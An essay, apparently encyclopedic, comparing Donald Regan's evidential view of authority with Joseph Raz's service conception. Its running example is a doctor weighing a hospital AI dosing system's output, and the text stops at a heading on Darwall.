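# Regan's evidential view of authority and AI outputs as evidence about what to do

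## Advice, commands and Raz's account of authority

Authority, in moral, political and legal philosophy, is the standing of some people and institutions to tell others what to do or what to believe. Practical authority is the standing to give others reasons or duties to act by telling them to act. Courts, army officers and parents claim it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one conception of it as a power to impose duties by issuing directives, or instructions. Theoretical authority is expertise, which makes someone's word a reason to believe something. For example, a good meteorologist's forecast of rain is a reason to believe that it will rain. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart because experts also have views about what people should do.

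Much of the recent debate about practical authority starts from the account given by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022). Finnis (2025), in *Joseph Raz*, ranks him as the outstanding investigator, over half a century, of how law can give people reasons and duties. Donald Regan, an American legal theorist, accepted much of Raz's account but argued that a directive does not normally give its subject a new reason to act. On Regan's evidential view of authority, a directive matters as evidence of reasons that exist apart from it, so an authority over action works much as an expert does.

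A case shows what divides them. A doctor is about to prescribe a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. She has read the patient's chart and settled on the usual dose. The hospital's system for calculating doses from patients' records then displays "halve the dose". Has she learned something, or does she have a new reason?

Suppose an AI system sends a doctor a message that a patient's dose should be halved. If the system drew on a blood result that she missed, the patient's weak kidneys were already a reason to halve the dose, and the message only brought them to her notice. If instead the hospital requires its doctors to follow the system, the message seems to give her a reason that she would not otherwise have had, whatever the state of the patient's kidneys. The lower dose may be the right choice in both cases, but the difference matters when she has good grounds to think that the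 output is wrong.

### What advice, requests and commands claim to do

The weak kidneys are a first-order reason, meaning an ordinary consideration for or against an action. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, explains that for Raz, such reasons come directly from interest, desire or morality. They often conflict, as when a low dose may leave the infection untreated and a high one may poison the patient. People ordinarily settle such conflicts by weighing all the relevant reasons and choosing the action they support most overall, which Raz calls acting on the balance of reasons.

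Raz also held, as Perry reports, that only facts settle what a person ought to do. Her beliefs about the facts explain why she acts, but they don't determine what she should do. The patient's kidneys therefore count in favour of the lower dose even while the doctor knows nothing about them. New information can change the doctor's view of her reasons without changing the reasons themselves.

That gap between reasons and beliefs about reasons is what Heidi Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), used to separate three ways of telling someone what to do. She defined each by what changes for a listener, Y, once a speaker, X, has spoken:

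- X has theoretical authority for Y exactly when X's statement that Y ought to do something gives Y a reason to believe that there are reasons to do it.
- X has influential authority over Y exactly when X's trying to get Y to do something gives Y a new reason to do it.
- X has practical authority over Y exactly when X's command gives Y a new and sufficient reason to do it.

Advice is associated with theoretical authority. If a reliable forecaster tells someone to take an umbrella, the listener has a reason to believe there are good reasons to take one, such as coming rain. The listener then weighs the rain in deciding, but does not count the advice as a further reason. Hurd argues that before anyone spoke, the listener already had all the reasons he would ever have to take the umbrella. The advice made it more probable that those reasons held, but did not change their balance. On this account,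 ignoring good advice may be irrational, but the advice itself does not oblige anyone to do anything.

Unlike advice, a request purports to give a person a new reason to act, namely that someone asked. This is so even when the request contains no new information, as when someone asks a friend for help and the need is already obvious. Hurd, following Raz and Hart, calls this a content-independent reason because it comes from the fact that somebody asked for the thing or ordered it. Within limits, the same person's request or order would have been a reason to do something quite different, even the opposite. The friend may weigh the request against other considerations and refuse.

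A mother who orders her son to take his umbrella, and answers his protests with "because I told you to", claims still more. She means her order to settle the matter by itself, barring him from acting on his reasons against taking the umbrella, rather than to be one more reason he weighs against his dislike of umbrellas.

The test for content-independence needs some care when the speaker is an expert, because an expert's word, like a command, can favour opposite actions. Had the system displayed "double the dose", a doctor who trusted it would have had some reason to double it. A better test is whether the speaker's word still gives the listener a reason to act once she knows that the speaker is mistaken. If the doctor finds that the system read another patient's blood result, its output no longer gives her any evidence about this patient. If the output had the force of a command, the mistake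 alone would not cancel that force, and she might still have a reason to obey, though perhaps one that the patient's safety defeats.

### The puzzle of obeying against one's judgment

Hurd opens with a driver who stops at a red light on an empty boulevard at two in the morning, with perfect visibility. If the light were advice, it would be bad advice, and the driver could go. Most people feel they should wait anyway. Yet acting on the balance of reasons as one sees it seems to be a basic rule of rationality, and the driver can see all the reasons.

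The doctor faces the same difficulty. If she has already decided on half the dose, an order to halve it does not change her choice. If she has examined everything and decided on the full dose, obeying means doing what she believes is a mistake because someone or something told her to. Hurd calls this the paradox of practical authority, and she thinks that acting on an instruction against the balance of reasons is close to the definition of irrationality. Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher who defended anarchism, had already made a moral version of this complaint. He argued that people have a duty to act on their own judgment about moral questions, and that they give up their autonomy when they obey. Hurd answers that Wolff's idea of autonomous judgment already depends on principles of rational choice, so the conceptual problem is deeper.

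Raz saw the problem in much the same terms. In his later restatement, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he describes it as the problem of what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another person. David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, summarizes Raz's solution as the idea that by letting someone else decide for you, you may become more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. The solution has to explain how letting someone else decide can be rational, and when a person has good grounds for doing it.

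### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that weighing first-order reasons is only one way people reason about action. Some reasons concern other reasons, and an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Michael Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, quotes Raz's later remark that the book's only novel thesis was that such reasons are widely used.

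Raz illustrates the idea with two examples, which Himma (2024) quotes at length in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*. Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. After a long and upsetting day she does not trust herself to assess it, so she turns it down. She claims to have a reason not to act on her view of the merits tonight, without claiming that the offer is bad. Jeremy, a soldier, receives an order to take a tradesman's van. A friend points out weighty reasons for refusing. Jeremy grants that the friend may be right but answers that it is not for him to decide what is best.

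On Raz's analysis, Jeremy's order is both a first-order reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against taking it. Raz calls this combination a protected reason. When an exclusionary reason conflicts with a first-order reason within its scope, it always prevails, but not by outweighing it. The scope has limits. A hospital rule might stop the doctor from acting on her own estimate of the patient's kidney function but leave her free to act on the discovery that the patient is allergic to the drug.

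If there are exclusionary reasons, the paradox rests on too simple a picture. What a person ought to do all things considered depends on exclusionary reasons as well as first-order ones, so she can act against the balance of first-order reasons without acting against reason.

Critics doubt that the examples prove as much. Hurd argues that Ann's tiredness is a reason for belief, not for action, because it is evidence that her calculations may contain false premises. This seems right about Ann, since her tiredness would stop mattering if she learned that exhausted people judge investments as well as rested ones do. Jeremy's case is harder to treat that way, because he does not doubt his friend's judgment or his own. Kenneth Himma proposes a simpler reading of it, on which the order is a very weighty first-order reason that only something like the need to prevent gross injustice can outweigh,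 and second-order reasons are unnecessary. He adds that even American military law does not require obedience to every order.

Perry sets out the consideration that Raz offered on the other side. If a soldier disobeys an order and turns out to have been right on the merits, his superior officer will feel torn, conceding that the soldier did the right thing but still holding that he was wrong to disregard the order. This reaction fits two standards of assessment better than a single scale. It is slight evidence, though, since people also feel torn when one strong reason slightly outweighs another. Hurd calls the idea of an exclusionary reason incoherent, while Himma objects instead that Raz nowhere shows that anyone needs it.

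### The arbitrator and the three theses

Exclusionary reasons would at most explain how obedience can make sense, not whom people should obey. Raz addressed the second question in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with what he called the service conception of authority, on which an authority's job is to mediate between people and the reasons that apply to them. In his main example, two people, say neighbours quarrelling over the cost of a shared wall, take their dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision.

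The arbitrator should decide by the considerations that already bear on the neighbours' dispute, such as who uses the wall and what they agreed when they built it. Raz generalised this as the dependence thesis, that authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct (quoted in Kenneth Himma, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to ...*, 2007). The thesis is a standard that real authorities often fail to meet. It doesn't confine them to serving their subjects' interests, because the reasons that apply to people include what they owe to others.

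According to Raz's normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts the authority's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Suppose that the doctor, working alone, chooses the right dose in 80 cases out of 100, and that by following the system she would choose it in 95. On this measure the system's directives have authority over her. They may have none over a kidney specialist who gets 98 right working alone.

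Raz accepted this unevenness. Perry notes that on Raz's account governments have authority piecemeal, with more over some people than others and less over most people than they claim. An authority can also satisfy the thesis without being wiser than its subjects. It may be better placed to get people to coordinate, or to get them out of situations in which each does worse because everyone pursues his own advantage. Raz later restricted authority to matters on which acting rightly is worth more than deciding for oneself. For example, many people would marry more wisely on expert instruction, but few would think that experts should therefore choose for them.

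The preemption thesis concerns how a person should treat a legitimate directive. When the arbitrator assigns two thirds of the cost to one neighbour, the award replaces the facts about who uses the wall as the guide to what the neighbours do. The award already reflects those facts, so weighing it alongside them would count them twice. Raz holds that an authority cannot mediate between people and their reasons if its subjects reconsider the case each time and treat the verdict as one more reason. Some philosophers have since extended the idea from action to belief.

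As Perry emphasises, preemption in Raz's account excludes acting on one's own judgment but leaves people free to form it. The losing neighbour may reconsider the case, conclude that the arbitrator misjudged it, and say so. A doctor bound by the dosing system could think the output wrong and report a software fault, but still prescribe the half dose.

A legitimate directive can bind people even when it is mistaken. Raz made this point about law in a 2009 interview with two Chinese scholars, published as Raz, Deng and Zhu (2025) in *Legal Philosophy Through the Perspectives of Moral and Political Philosophy*. He judged authorities by "right reason", which is where an act or a law stands once all the conflicting considerations for and against it are taken into account. A law may fail that standard and still oblige people to obey, because it belongs to a legitimate legal system. How likely officials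 are to decide correctly affects their legitimacy, but being legitimate and being correct in a given case are logically independent. The duty to obey has limits. In Raz's example of neighbours who take a dispute to an arbitrator, they may ignore the award if someone bribed him, if he was drunk when he considered the case, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up.

Taken together, Raz's dependence thesis and normal justification thesis leave unexplained what a directive adds to the reasons people already have. The arbitrator should go by reasons the neighbours already had, and his decision binds them because following it makes them more likely to do what those reasons required. Likewise, the system earns its standing with the doctor by tracking facts about the patient that were already reasons for a lower dose. Raz concludes that she now has one more reason, which also excludes some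 of the others. But up to that last step, his description fits Hurd's adviser just as well, who adds nothing to the balance of reasons. Regan pressed this point against Raz in 1989. Perry, writing in the same law review volume, found Regan persuasive that Raz's account, though broadly correct, cannot show that people have a duty to obey even a legitimate authority.

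## Regan's view that a directive indicates reasons

Regan came to the question through the law. In *Law's Halo* (1986), he wrote that there is no general moral obligation to obey the law. But people in a reasonably just society feel strongly inclined to give the law a kind of moral halo, and he thought they were partly right to do so. He therefore set out to explain what moral significance the law could have without a duty to obey it.

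In one of Regan's cases, a driver comes to a red light in the desert. Regan stipulates that nobody is watching, so the driver cannot set a bad example, and that driving on will not weaken his resolve to obey other laws when obeying them would do some good. Regan concludes that the driver has no reason to stop. A red light in traffic is different because the law creates expectations about what drivers will do, and those expectations create a moral obligation to stop. Regan adds that the law could create this obligation even if nobody believed in a moral obligation to obey the law. Similarly, he thinks promises often create obligations, but these vary so much in strength that he denies there is anything worth calling "the obligation to keep promises".

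Part of the halo concerns what morality requires of a citizen before she disobeys the law. Raz had suggested that a citizen might trust the institutions of a generally good legal system, mainly as a permissible reason for obeying. Regan emphasized what morality demands of her. Such a demand makes sense if laws are often good evidence of what people ought to do anyway, because someone who breaks a law without thinking then ignores evidence about right and wrong. That is a fault even if the law itself does not bind her.

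### Intrinsic and indicative reasons

Regan distinguished two kinds of reason to explain how a law or an order can matter in this way. An intrinsic reason is a fact that counts in itself for or against an action. An indicative reason is a fact that counts only because it is a sign of intrinsic reasons. He introduced these terms in *Law's Halo* but dropped them in *Authority and Value*, his 1989 article on Raz, where he wrote of reasons for action "in the strict sense" and "in the loose sense" to stay close to Raz's vocabulary. In *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* (1990), he regretted the change and returned to the original terms.

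The Czech legal theorist Jana Kokešová (2025) illustrates the difference between intrinsic and indicative reasons in *Donald Regan vs. servisní koncepce autority* ("Donald Regan vs. the service conception of authority"). The fact that a chemical is harmful is an intrinsic reason not to swallow it. If an animal dies after eating some, its death is an indicative reason, because it suggests that the chemical is harmful but doesn't make it any more dangerous.

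The same distinction applies to a doctor whose dosing system displays "halve the dose". The harm that the full dose would do to a patient with weak kidneys counts in itself. The message is a sign of that harm, and its force depends on how good a sign it is. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 2,000 patients have weak kidneys, and that the system displays "halve the dose" for 95 of them and, by mistake, for 95 of the other 1,900. Before the doctor looks at the screen, the chance that her patient has weak kidneys is 5 per cent. After she sees the message it is 50 per cent, since 95 of the 190 patients who get the message have them. That may well make the lower dose the sensible choice, although nothing about the patient has changed. If the system displayed the message at the same rate for both groups, the message would indicate nothing about the patient's kidneys, and on Regan's view the doctor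 would have no reason of any kind to act on it.

Raz separates reasons for action from reasons for belief, and indicative reasons can look like they are just reasons for belief. Regan largely accepts this. Reasons for belief are a broader class, since people have reasons to believe many things that don't affect what they do, but he finds it plausible to equate indicative reasons with reasons for belief where the beliefs bear on action. Calling a sign a reason for action still makes some sense, because people cite signs when they explain their actions. For example, someone asked why they brought an umbrella can answer, "The forecast was bad."

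### From Raz's premises to Regan's conclusion

Regan accepted the theses that make up Raz's service conception of authority. He disputed what follows from them. His argument, leaving aside cases in which people need to coordinate, runs roughly like this:

1. By Raz's normal justification thesis, what justifies people in following an authority is that they conform better that way to reasons that already apply to them.
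2. A directive helps them to do so because the authority has considered those reasons and usually judges them well.
3. Something that helps people by being a reliable guide to other facts is a sign of those facts.
4. A sign does not come to matter in itself by being reliable, or because people do well to rely on it.
5. So a directive that passes Raz's own test gives its subject an indicative reason, and nothing in the test turns it into an intrinsic one.

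Raz could hardly object to the first two steps, which come from his own account. Regan finds it incongruous to combine them with the claim that directives are "facts that matter in themselves". If the point of authority is to help people do what other reasons require, it is odd for that help to become one more thing they must respond to for its own sake.

The dispute is over the fourth step. A speed limit example in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) shows how Raz would object to it. Over the long run, a driver conforms better to her reasons by keeping to the posted limit than by estimating the fastest safe speed herself. For Raz, this fact makes the limit a genuine reason that replaces her own estimates. Regan thinks the premises show only that she should treat the limit as if it were a reason. A man who is always late may do better if he sets his watch ten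 minutes fast and goes by it, but the watch is still wrong. Regan similarly objected that it is circular to argue that consent creates a duty because it would be good if it did.

The watch comparison doesn't settle the matter, because what counts as a reason might depend partly on which policies serve people well, while the time doesn't depend on anyone's policy. If reasons do depend on policies in this way, the speed limit might be a reason for a driver precisely because the driver does best by treating it as one. But a defender of Raz has to argue for that view of reasons, because the normal justification thesis doesn't contain it.

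Raz also had a more practical argument, that authorities can help people conform to their reasons only if directives preempt. Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, separates this argument from the one that appeals to people feeling torn when a disobedient soldier turns out to have been right. That reaction, Rocchè says, may show that people think orders exclude some of their reasons, but people may be mistaken. To show that orders really do exclude reasons, Raz needs the claim about the function of authorities.

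Regan responded by looking for another way to give people the same help. According to Kokešová, his strategy in the 1989 article was to argue that if authorities can do everything Raz wants from them without creating new reasons, Raz's theses do not show that they create any.

### Indicator-rules

Regan replaced Raz's new reasons with indicator-rules, which he described as a special use that people can make of unusually reliable indicative reasons. A person ordinarily weighs an indicative reason along with whatever else she knows, but when she adopts an indicator-rule, she acts on that reason without weighing it.

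Regan's main example in *Authority and Value*, as Kokešová recounts it, is a university teacher who might become romantically involved with a student. Students are adults, but most are young and in a subordinate position, so one of them might stay in such a relationship unwillingly. The harm to the student is what matters in itself, but the teacher can almost never be sure whether a given relationship would cause harm, and he is hardly impartial. He does better to adopt a rule against relationships with students and apply it automatically than to judge each case on its merits with too little information. The rule also saves him time. Nobody imposes it on him, and he need not tell anyone about it.

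The teacher should not keep reconsidering whether the rule is a good one, since that would bring back the case-by-case weighing the rule was meant to spare him. But he may learn something that shows the rule is a poor one. Kokešová describes a student of the teacher's own age who has no plans to finish the degree and doesn't care about marks. The inequality that justified the rule is missing here, so the teacher may replace the rule with a narrower one. He then has no reason to follow the old rule.

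An indicator-rule can also refer to a person. Kokešová imagines that the teacher has a friend, Tomáš, who has excellent moral judgment, and that the teacher adopts the rule of doing whatever Tomáš says. Regan words this kind of rule as "follow the directives of (the entity in question)" and thinks that people often have reason to adopt it towards an authority. They have such reason in matters that the authority judges better than they do.

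This gives Regan a form of preemption. Take again the doctor who chooses the right dose in 80 cases out of 100 by herself and would choose it in 95 by following the dosing system. If her feeling of certainty is a poor guide to when she is right, she will get fewer than 95 right by overruling the system whenever she feels sure, so she has good reason to adopt the rule of giving the displayed dose without recalculating. Regan calls this the "indicative exclusionary force" that directives often have. It affects only how she decides. The facts she leaves out of her deliberation still make the dose right or wrong, and the system's message is not one of those facts.

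In practice, people who follow Regan's account of authority may behave like people who follow Raz's. Raz recommended an "indirect strategy", in which people guide their actions by one standard in order to conform better to another, and a person who follows an indicator-rule does this. Rocchè suggests that such strategies simplify decisions but are mentally taxing, because people must follow a rule they know to be imperfect instead of doing what comes naturally. He has no data for this hypothesis, but if it is true, it applies to Regan's rules as much as to Raz's reasons.

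Kokešová objects that Regan's rules let new reasons back in, using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch. A doctor who tells a patient that he needs treatment only points out a reason the patient already has. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car triggers a reason the driver already had, the reason not to kill people, and may do so without noticing the car. Someone who makes a request, a promise or a command also triggers a standing reason, such as a reason to keep promises, but deliberately creates a new reason to do some particular thing.

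On Kokešová's reading, Regan wants commands to work as mere triggers. Tomáš's words are such a trigger because they set off a rule the teacher has given himself. She replies that governments are unlike Tomáš, who means only to advise and knows nothing of the teacher's rule. A government means its words as commands, knows that people have reason to follow them, and leaves only one way of complying. When it orders people to pay a tax, their reason to pay comes from the government's will. She concludes that even the authorities Regan describes create new reasons.

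Her conclusion depends on the earlier claim that the teacher gives himself a new reason merely by adopting his rule, because there is a reason to follow rules as such. Regan need not grant this. The teacher should leave his rule alone because he will decide worse if he keeps reopening it. That is a reason to choose one way of deciding over another, but it doesn't make the rule matter in itself. Kokešová anticipates the point that Regan's rules lapse when something better turns up. She replies that a promise to water a neighbour's plants also lapses if another friend waters them first, yet it was binding until then. But someone who breaks such a promise out of laziness lets the neighbour down even if the friend happens to save the plants. A teacher who breaks his private rule in a case where no harm was possible may have been reckless, but he has let nobody down. Kokešová also sets aside the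 distinction between intrinsic and indicative reasons because she thinks it makes no difference to her classification, although Regan's denial that orders create new reasons rests on it.

Her argument is stronger for taxes than for doses. Before the government fixes a sum, nobody has a reason to pay exactly that sum, and the right amount for each person depends partly on what the government chooses. But the right dose for a patient doesn't depend on what the dosing system displays.

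### Does Regan turn authorities into experts?

Commentators often say that Regan reduces practical authority to theoretical authority. Rocchè, for example, quotes the legal philosopher Noam Gur's summary that, for Regan, directives are never themselves reasons for action and can only indicate reasons that already exist. This reading is accurate about where a directive usually gets its force, but it is a poor guide to how Regan thinks people should respond to one.

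A person who follows an indicator-rule does not weigh the reasons himself, unlike Hurd's listener, who is advised to take an umbrella and still does his own weighing. Regan was careful to say that an indicator-rule is not just an indicative reason, and that nobody can understand indicator-rules without already understanding indicative reasons. Where an authority is reliable enough to follow as a rule, he does not recommend that people hear what it has to say and then make up their own minds, though a reader who knows only the short summary will probably think he does. Raz thought that policy would throw away the benefits of authority.

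But Regan's account treats experts in the same way. The teacher can adopt a rule of doing what Tomáš says even though he only gives advice, and a patient can adopt one towards her doctor. The summary is therefore right that a single explanation covers authorities and experts, as long as it is read as allowing deference to both. The summary also leaves out Regan's exception for coordination. In those cases a directive may be more than an indicator, because it can make one option stand out and so change what other people will do, though Regan still traces its importance to the facts it brings about.

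### When the authority is clearly wrong

The two accounts differ when a normally reliable authority has plainly made a mistake. Raz held that even a mistaken directive can bind, because subjects who could challenge every mistake would lose the benefit of accepting a better judge than themselves. To check an ordinary directive for mistakes, a subject would have to work through the case again, and her reasoning is less reliable than the authority's.

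Some mistakes, however, are obvious without redoing the calculation. Suppose someone has typed a patient's weight as 7 kilograms instead of 70, and the dosing system displays a dose fit for a baby. The doctor can see that the patient is an adult, so she can tell the dose is wrong even if she is no better than the system at calculating doses.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz suspended judgment on how clear mistakes affect a directive. Regan thought this hesitation counted against Raz. If directives were intrinsic reasons, a clearly mistaken one should still be a reason, though other reasons might outweigh it. The doctor would then have some reason to give a grown man a baby's dose, because the system displayed it. If directives are signs, there is no cause to hesitate, because the doctor knows that this one is misleading and so it has no force for her.

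Raz replied that he had suspended judgment only about whether a clear mistake puts a directive outside the authority's jurisdiction, the range of matters it has the standing to decide. Everyone agrees that a directive outside its author's jurisdiction gives people no reason to comply. On this reading, his hesitation was about the limits of authority and did not affect his account of what directives do within those limits.

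Regan answers that there is no real doubt about jurisdiction in these cases. People do not normally think that an official exceeds his jurisdiction by deciding wrongly, even very wrongly. A court that misreads a contract, for example, has still decided a case within its jurisdiction. Regan also has in mind the sort of case that the authority normally decides better than the individual does, so the normal justification thesis gives the authority jurisdiction here if it ever does. If the thesis can turn directives into intrinsic reasons at all, it should do so in these cases.

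Raz's defenders could respond that the doctor does best to follow the system except where its error is plain, so the system's authority never extended to plain errors. This position is coherent, but it makes the limits of authority depend on whether the particular directive is a visibly bad guide to the subject's reasons, as one would expect if directives were signs of those reasons. It would also be hard to distinguish a doctor who accepts this position from one who follows Regan's indicator-rule with an exception for obvious mistakes.

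Both sides face the practical question of how wide the exception should be. The system gives the wrong dose in 5 cases out of 100. Suppose 2 of those errors are as obvious as the mistyped weight, and the doctor corrects them and otherwise follows the system. She will be right in 97 cases. But if she also mistakes 3 correct doses for errors and changes them to wrong ones, she will be right in only 94, which is worse than if she had always followed the system. Raz's worry about challenges applies to this second case. It concerns how well people can tell when an authority has gone wrong, and it does not support the idea that a directive known to be wrong is still a reason.

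Courts are a harder case for Regan. The losing party usually has to comply with a judgment that contains a clear mistake until a higher court reverses it, and most people think this is right. Regan can say that there are other reasons to comply, such as the need for disputes to end and the trouble that would follow if each party decided for itself which judgments were clearly mistaken. These are ordinary reasons, and they do not apply to a dosing error.

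Regan credits Perry with a point that supports the same conclusion. On Raz's account, directives and promises both exclude some of a person's other reasons. A directive does this because it represents those reasons, which the authority has already taken into account. A promise represents nothing and simply makes certain reasons irrelevant. Regan thinks Perry is right to ask whether exclusion on such different grounds is likely to work the same way when people deliberate. If a directive excludes reasons only because it already reflects them, one would expect the exclusion to end where the authority has plainly overlooked something. But a promise to help someone move house still binds if the person who made it later sees that staying at home would be more useful.

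### Whether following an authority is obeying it

Regan begins his 1990 article by noting that his and Raz's views look very similar when compared with the whole range of views in political philosophy. He says that on most points they at least understand what they disagree about. The exceptions are issues about how directives function as reasons and whether people who follow an authority in the proper way can be said to "obey" it.

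His doubt about the word follows from his account of reasons. In the usual sense, a person obeys when she does something because someone told her to. The mother in Hurd's example wants her son to take his umbrella because she told him to, and she would not be satisfied if he took it because he thinks she is a good judge of the weather. On Regan's account, however, a proper subject treats the authority only as a good judge. She complies because the directive is a reliable sign of what she has reason to do, and because acting on such signs works out better than deciding for herself. A sailor who always shortens sail when the barometer falls acts in much the same way, and nobody would say that he obeys the barometer. Regan's remarks on consent fit this reading, because he treats asking why consent creates an obligation to obey as asking why consent is an intrinsic reason.

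One could reply that the rule-follower does obey in every way that matters. Once she has adopted the rule, her thinking starts and ends with the directive. If asked why she is filling in a form in triplicate, she will say that the office requires it. She will mention the office's reliability only if asked why she follows its instructions at all. Raz's subject would have to answer this second question in much the same way, since on Raz's account too an authority has its standing because it helps people conform to their reasons. If that answer shows that the rule-follower isn't really obeying, then Raz's subjects don't obey either.

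The reply is fair as a point about the word, but it does less to support the idea of a duty to obey. Regan's subject who ignores a directive may be foolish, and if other people's safety depends on her judgment, she may also be doing something wrong. It is wrong because of the risk she takes with those people, and the directive is evidence of that risk. She does no further wrong by departing from what the authority said. This is close to the conclusion Regan had already reached in *Law's Halo*, that laws often create moral obligations although there is no general obligation to obey them.

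### If reasons simply are evidence

Regan's view depends on the distinction between facts that count in themselves and facts that are only signs. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's account of reasons threatens to erase it. In *Reasons: Explanations or Evidence?* (2008), they argue that a reason for doing something simply is evidence that one ought to do it. The patient's weak kidneys are evidence that the doctor ought to halve the dose, and so is the message from a reliable dosing system. On this account, both are reasons in the same sense, and Regan is wrong to say that the message gives the doctor no new reason, since she now has evidence that she lacked before.

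Star applied the account to authority in his part of the 2011 paper with Delmas. Star and Delmas treat practical authority as one kind of a more general authority that reasons have. On their view, it differs from theoretical authority only in that it concerns action instead of belief. Star wants to explain preemptive and exclusionary reasons differently from Raz, using the idea of reasons as evidence. He thinks that such reasons occur in belief as well as in action, and that one explanation should cover both. He rejects Regan's way of sorting reasons but agrees with him that authority over action and authority over belief have a good deal in common.

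Regan could still draw his distinction within the new theory. The patient's weak kidneys help make the full dose dangerous, while the message does not. A different message alone would not have changed the right dose, whereas healthy kidneys would have, even with the same message. If the doctor already has the blood result and knows how to interpret it, a message calculated from that result gives her little further evidence, even though it is a reason by Kearns and Star's definition. So some evidence consists of facts that help to make an action right, and some consists of facts that merely go along with its being right, which are more or less Regan's intrinsic and indicative reasons.

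The objection does require Regan to give up the formula that a directive gives no new reason. He would have to say something longer, for instance that a directive gives people new evidence and nothing else. A clearly mistaken directive would still lose its force, because once the doctor knows that someone mistyped the patient's weight, the displayed dose is no longer evidence of what she ought to give.

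The formula has more serious trouble when people have to act before anyone knows the facts. Raz, Regan and Perry all hold that facts guide action and that beliefs only explain it. But Regan agrees with Perry that practical reasoning must sometimes use probabilities, and he admits that it is far from obvious how to describe such reasoning on this model. Suppose the doctor whose screen raises the chance of weak kidneys from 5 to 50 per cent has no time for a test, and her patient's kidneys are in fact healthy. If only the facts determine what she ought to do, she ought to give the full dose, and the message has misled her. Yet giving the full dose at even odds of poisoning her patient would be reckless, and it seems natural to say that she ought to give half. If we say that, the message did change what she ought to do.

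Regan's best reply is that any other sign would also have changed what the doctor ought to do. A note in the chart about swollen ankles, or a remark from the patient's wife about an old kidney infection, might have raised the probability just as much, and no one would conclude that the wife had authority over the doctor. If what people ought to do depends on their evidence, directives can change what they ought to do, but only as other evidence does.

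## What Raz and his defenders say the evidential view loses

If directives change what people ought to do only in the way other evidence does, people should be able to treat an authority like a barometer. They can stop trusting it when they find a better instrument, and ignoring it is foolish at worst. Raz's defenders reply that nobody treats a court or a commanding officer this way, and that authorities would be much less useful if people did. Raz answered Regan and other critics in *Facing Up* (1989). In *The Problem of Authority*, he modified parts of his account and defended it against some of the criticism, but acknowledged that it may seem too thin because it relies on very few ideas.

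The debate is mainly about four things that Raz and his defenders say the evidential view loses. On that view, they say, a directive would not bind someone who thinks it mistaken, and disobeying it would not be a breach of duty. An authority could not resolve a dispute between people who have different evidence, and its directive would not settle what to do.

### Binding people who disagree

People should revise their plans when they get better evidence. Someone who planned a picnic around the morning forecast should drop the plan if the noon forecast is for rain. A binding directive seems to work differently. The neighbour told to pay two thirds of the cost of the wall must do so even if he thinks the arbitrator misjudged the case. This is the main reason to have an arbitrator, since an award that bound only the people who agreed with it would never change what anyone did.

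Regan can explain some of this firmness, because disagreeing with a directive is not the same as having better evidence. The doctor in the earlier example chooses the right dose in 80 cases out of 100, and the dosing system is right in 95. If there are only two possible doses and her errors are independent of the system's, then over 100 patients the system will be right and the doctor wrong about 19 times, and the reverse will happen about 4 times. So when they disagree, the chance that the system's message is right falls from 95 per cent to 83 (19 cases out of 23). The message is still the better guide, and she should follow it even though she thinks it is mistaken.

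The two accounts give different answers when better evidence arrives. Suppose the hospital buys a second system that is right in 98 cases out of 100, and the two systems display different doses. On Regan's view the doctor should go by the second. Raz's normal justification thesis, read literally, requires only that she do better by following an authority than by trying to follow her reasons directly. Both systems meet that test, so both would bind her. A defender of Raz would want to say that only the better system does, but the natural reason to give is that it is the better guide to the right dose, which is also why evidence gives way to better evidence.

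Some people feel that a binding directive takes something from them even when it is correct, because they value using their own judgment. Raz answered in 2006 that people value their judgment because its purpose is to bring them into line with their reasons, and that they can serve that purpose by following someone who judges better. This explains why deferring can be rational, but it doesn't help Raz show that the directive is a new reason. It also makes it harder to see why a directive should keep any force once its subject knows that it is wrong, as in the cases of clear mistakes that Regan raised against him.

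So when an authority's standing comes from its good judgment, Regan's view loses nothing real. It gives up only a force that would remain after a mistake was discovered, and Regan denies that a good judge's word ever had such force.

### Disobedience as a breach of duty

A man who leaves his umbrella at home despite the forecast is foolish and gets wet, but a nurse who ignores an order from the head of her ward may have to answer for it even if no patient comes to harm. Raz built this difference into his idea of authority. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) quotes a passage in which Raz says that a person who uses power exercises authority only if she also appeals to people to comply, and that the appeal makes sense because it invokes a duty to obey. In 2006 he added that people who exercise authority impose new duties on others simply by expressing an intention to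 do so, which a forecaster can't do.

Moore calls this ability a normative power, an idea that Raz developed in the 1970s. People also use normative powers when they promise, take oaths or give consent. In *Raz and His Critics*, a defence of Raz's account, Craig (2009) borrows Raz's case of a secretary whose boss has given him permission to open her mail. It is hard to see the permission as evidence, because the secretary may have known for years that his boss would not mind, but he still ought to have left the letters alone until she gave permission.

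Regan can easily accept this case. The boss has an interest in controlling who reads her letters, and she exercises that control by giving permission, so her words matter in themselves. Regan only needs to deny that a directive matters in itself merely because its author is a good judge. He can also say that a nurse who ignores a reliable order has wronged the patients she put at risk.

His account leaves out the wrong that disobedience can do to the authority. Suppose a pharmacist who knows far more about drugs than a doctor tells her to halve a dose, and she ignores him. He can accuse her of recklessness, but he can't complain that she owed it to him to do as he said. The hospital's medical director might be able to make that complaint, although she may know less about drugs than either of them. Craig quotes the political philosopher A. John Simmons, who says that an arrangement can be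 justified by showing that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Simmons says that legitimating an arrangement in which some people control others also requires a special moral relationship between those particular people.

### Darwall's financial expert

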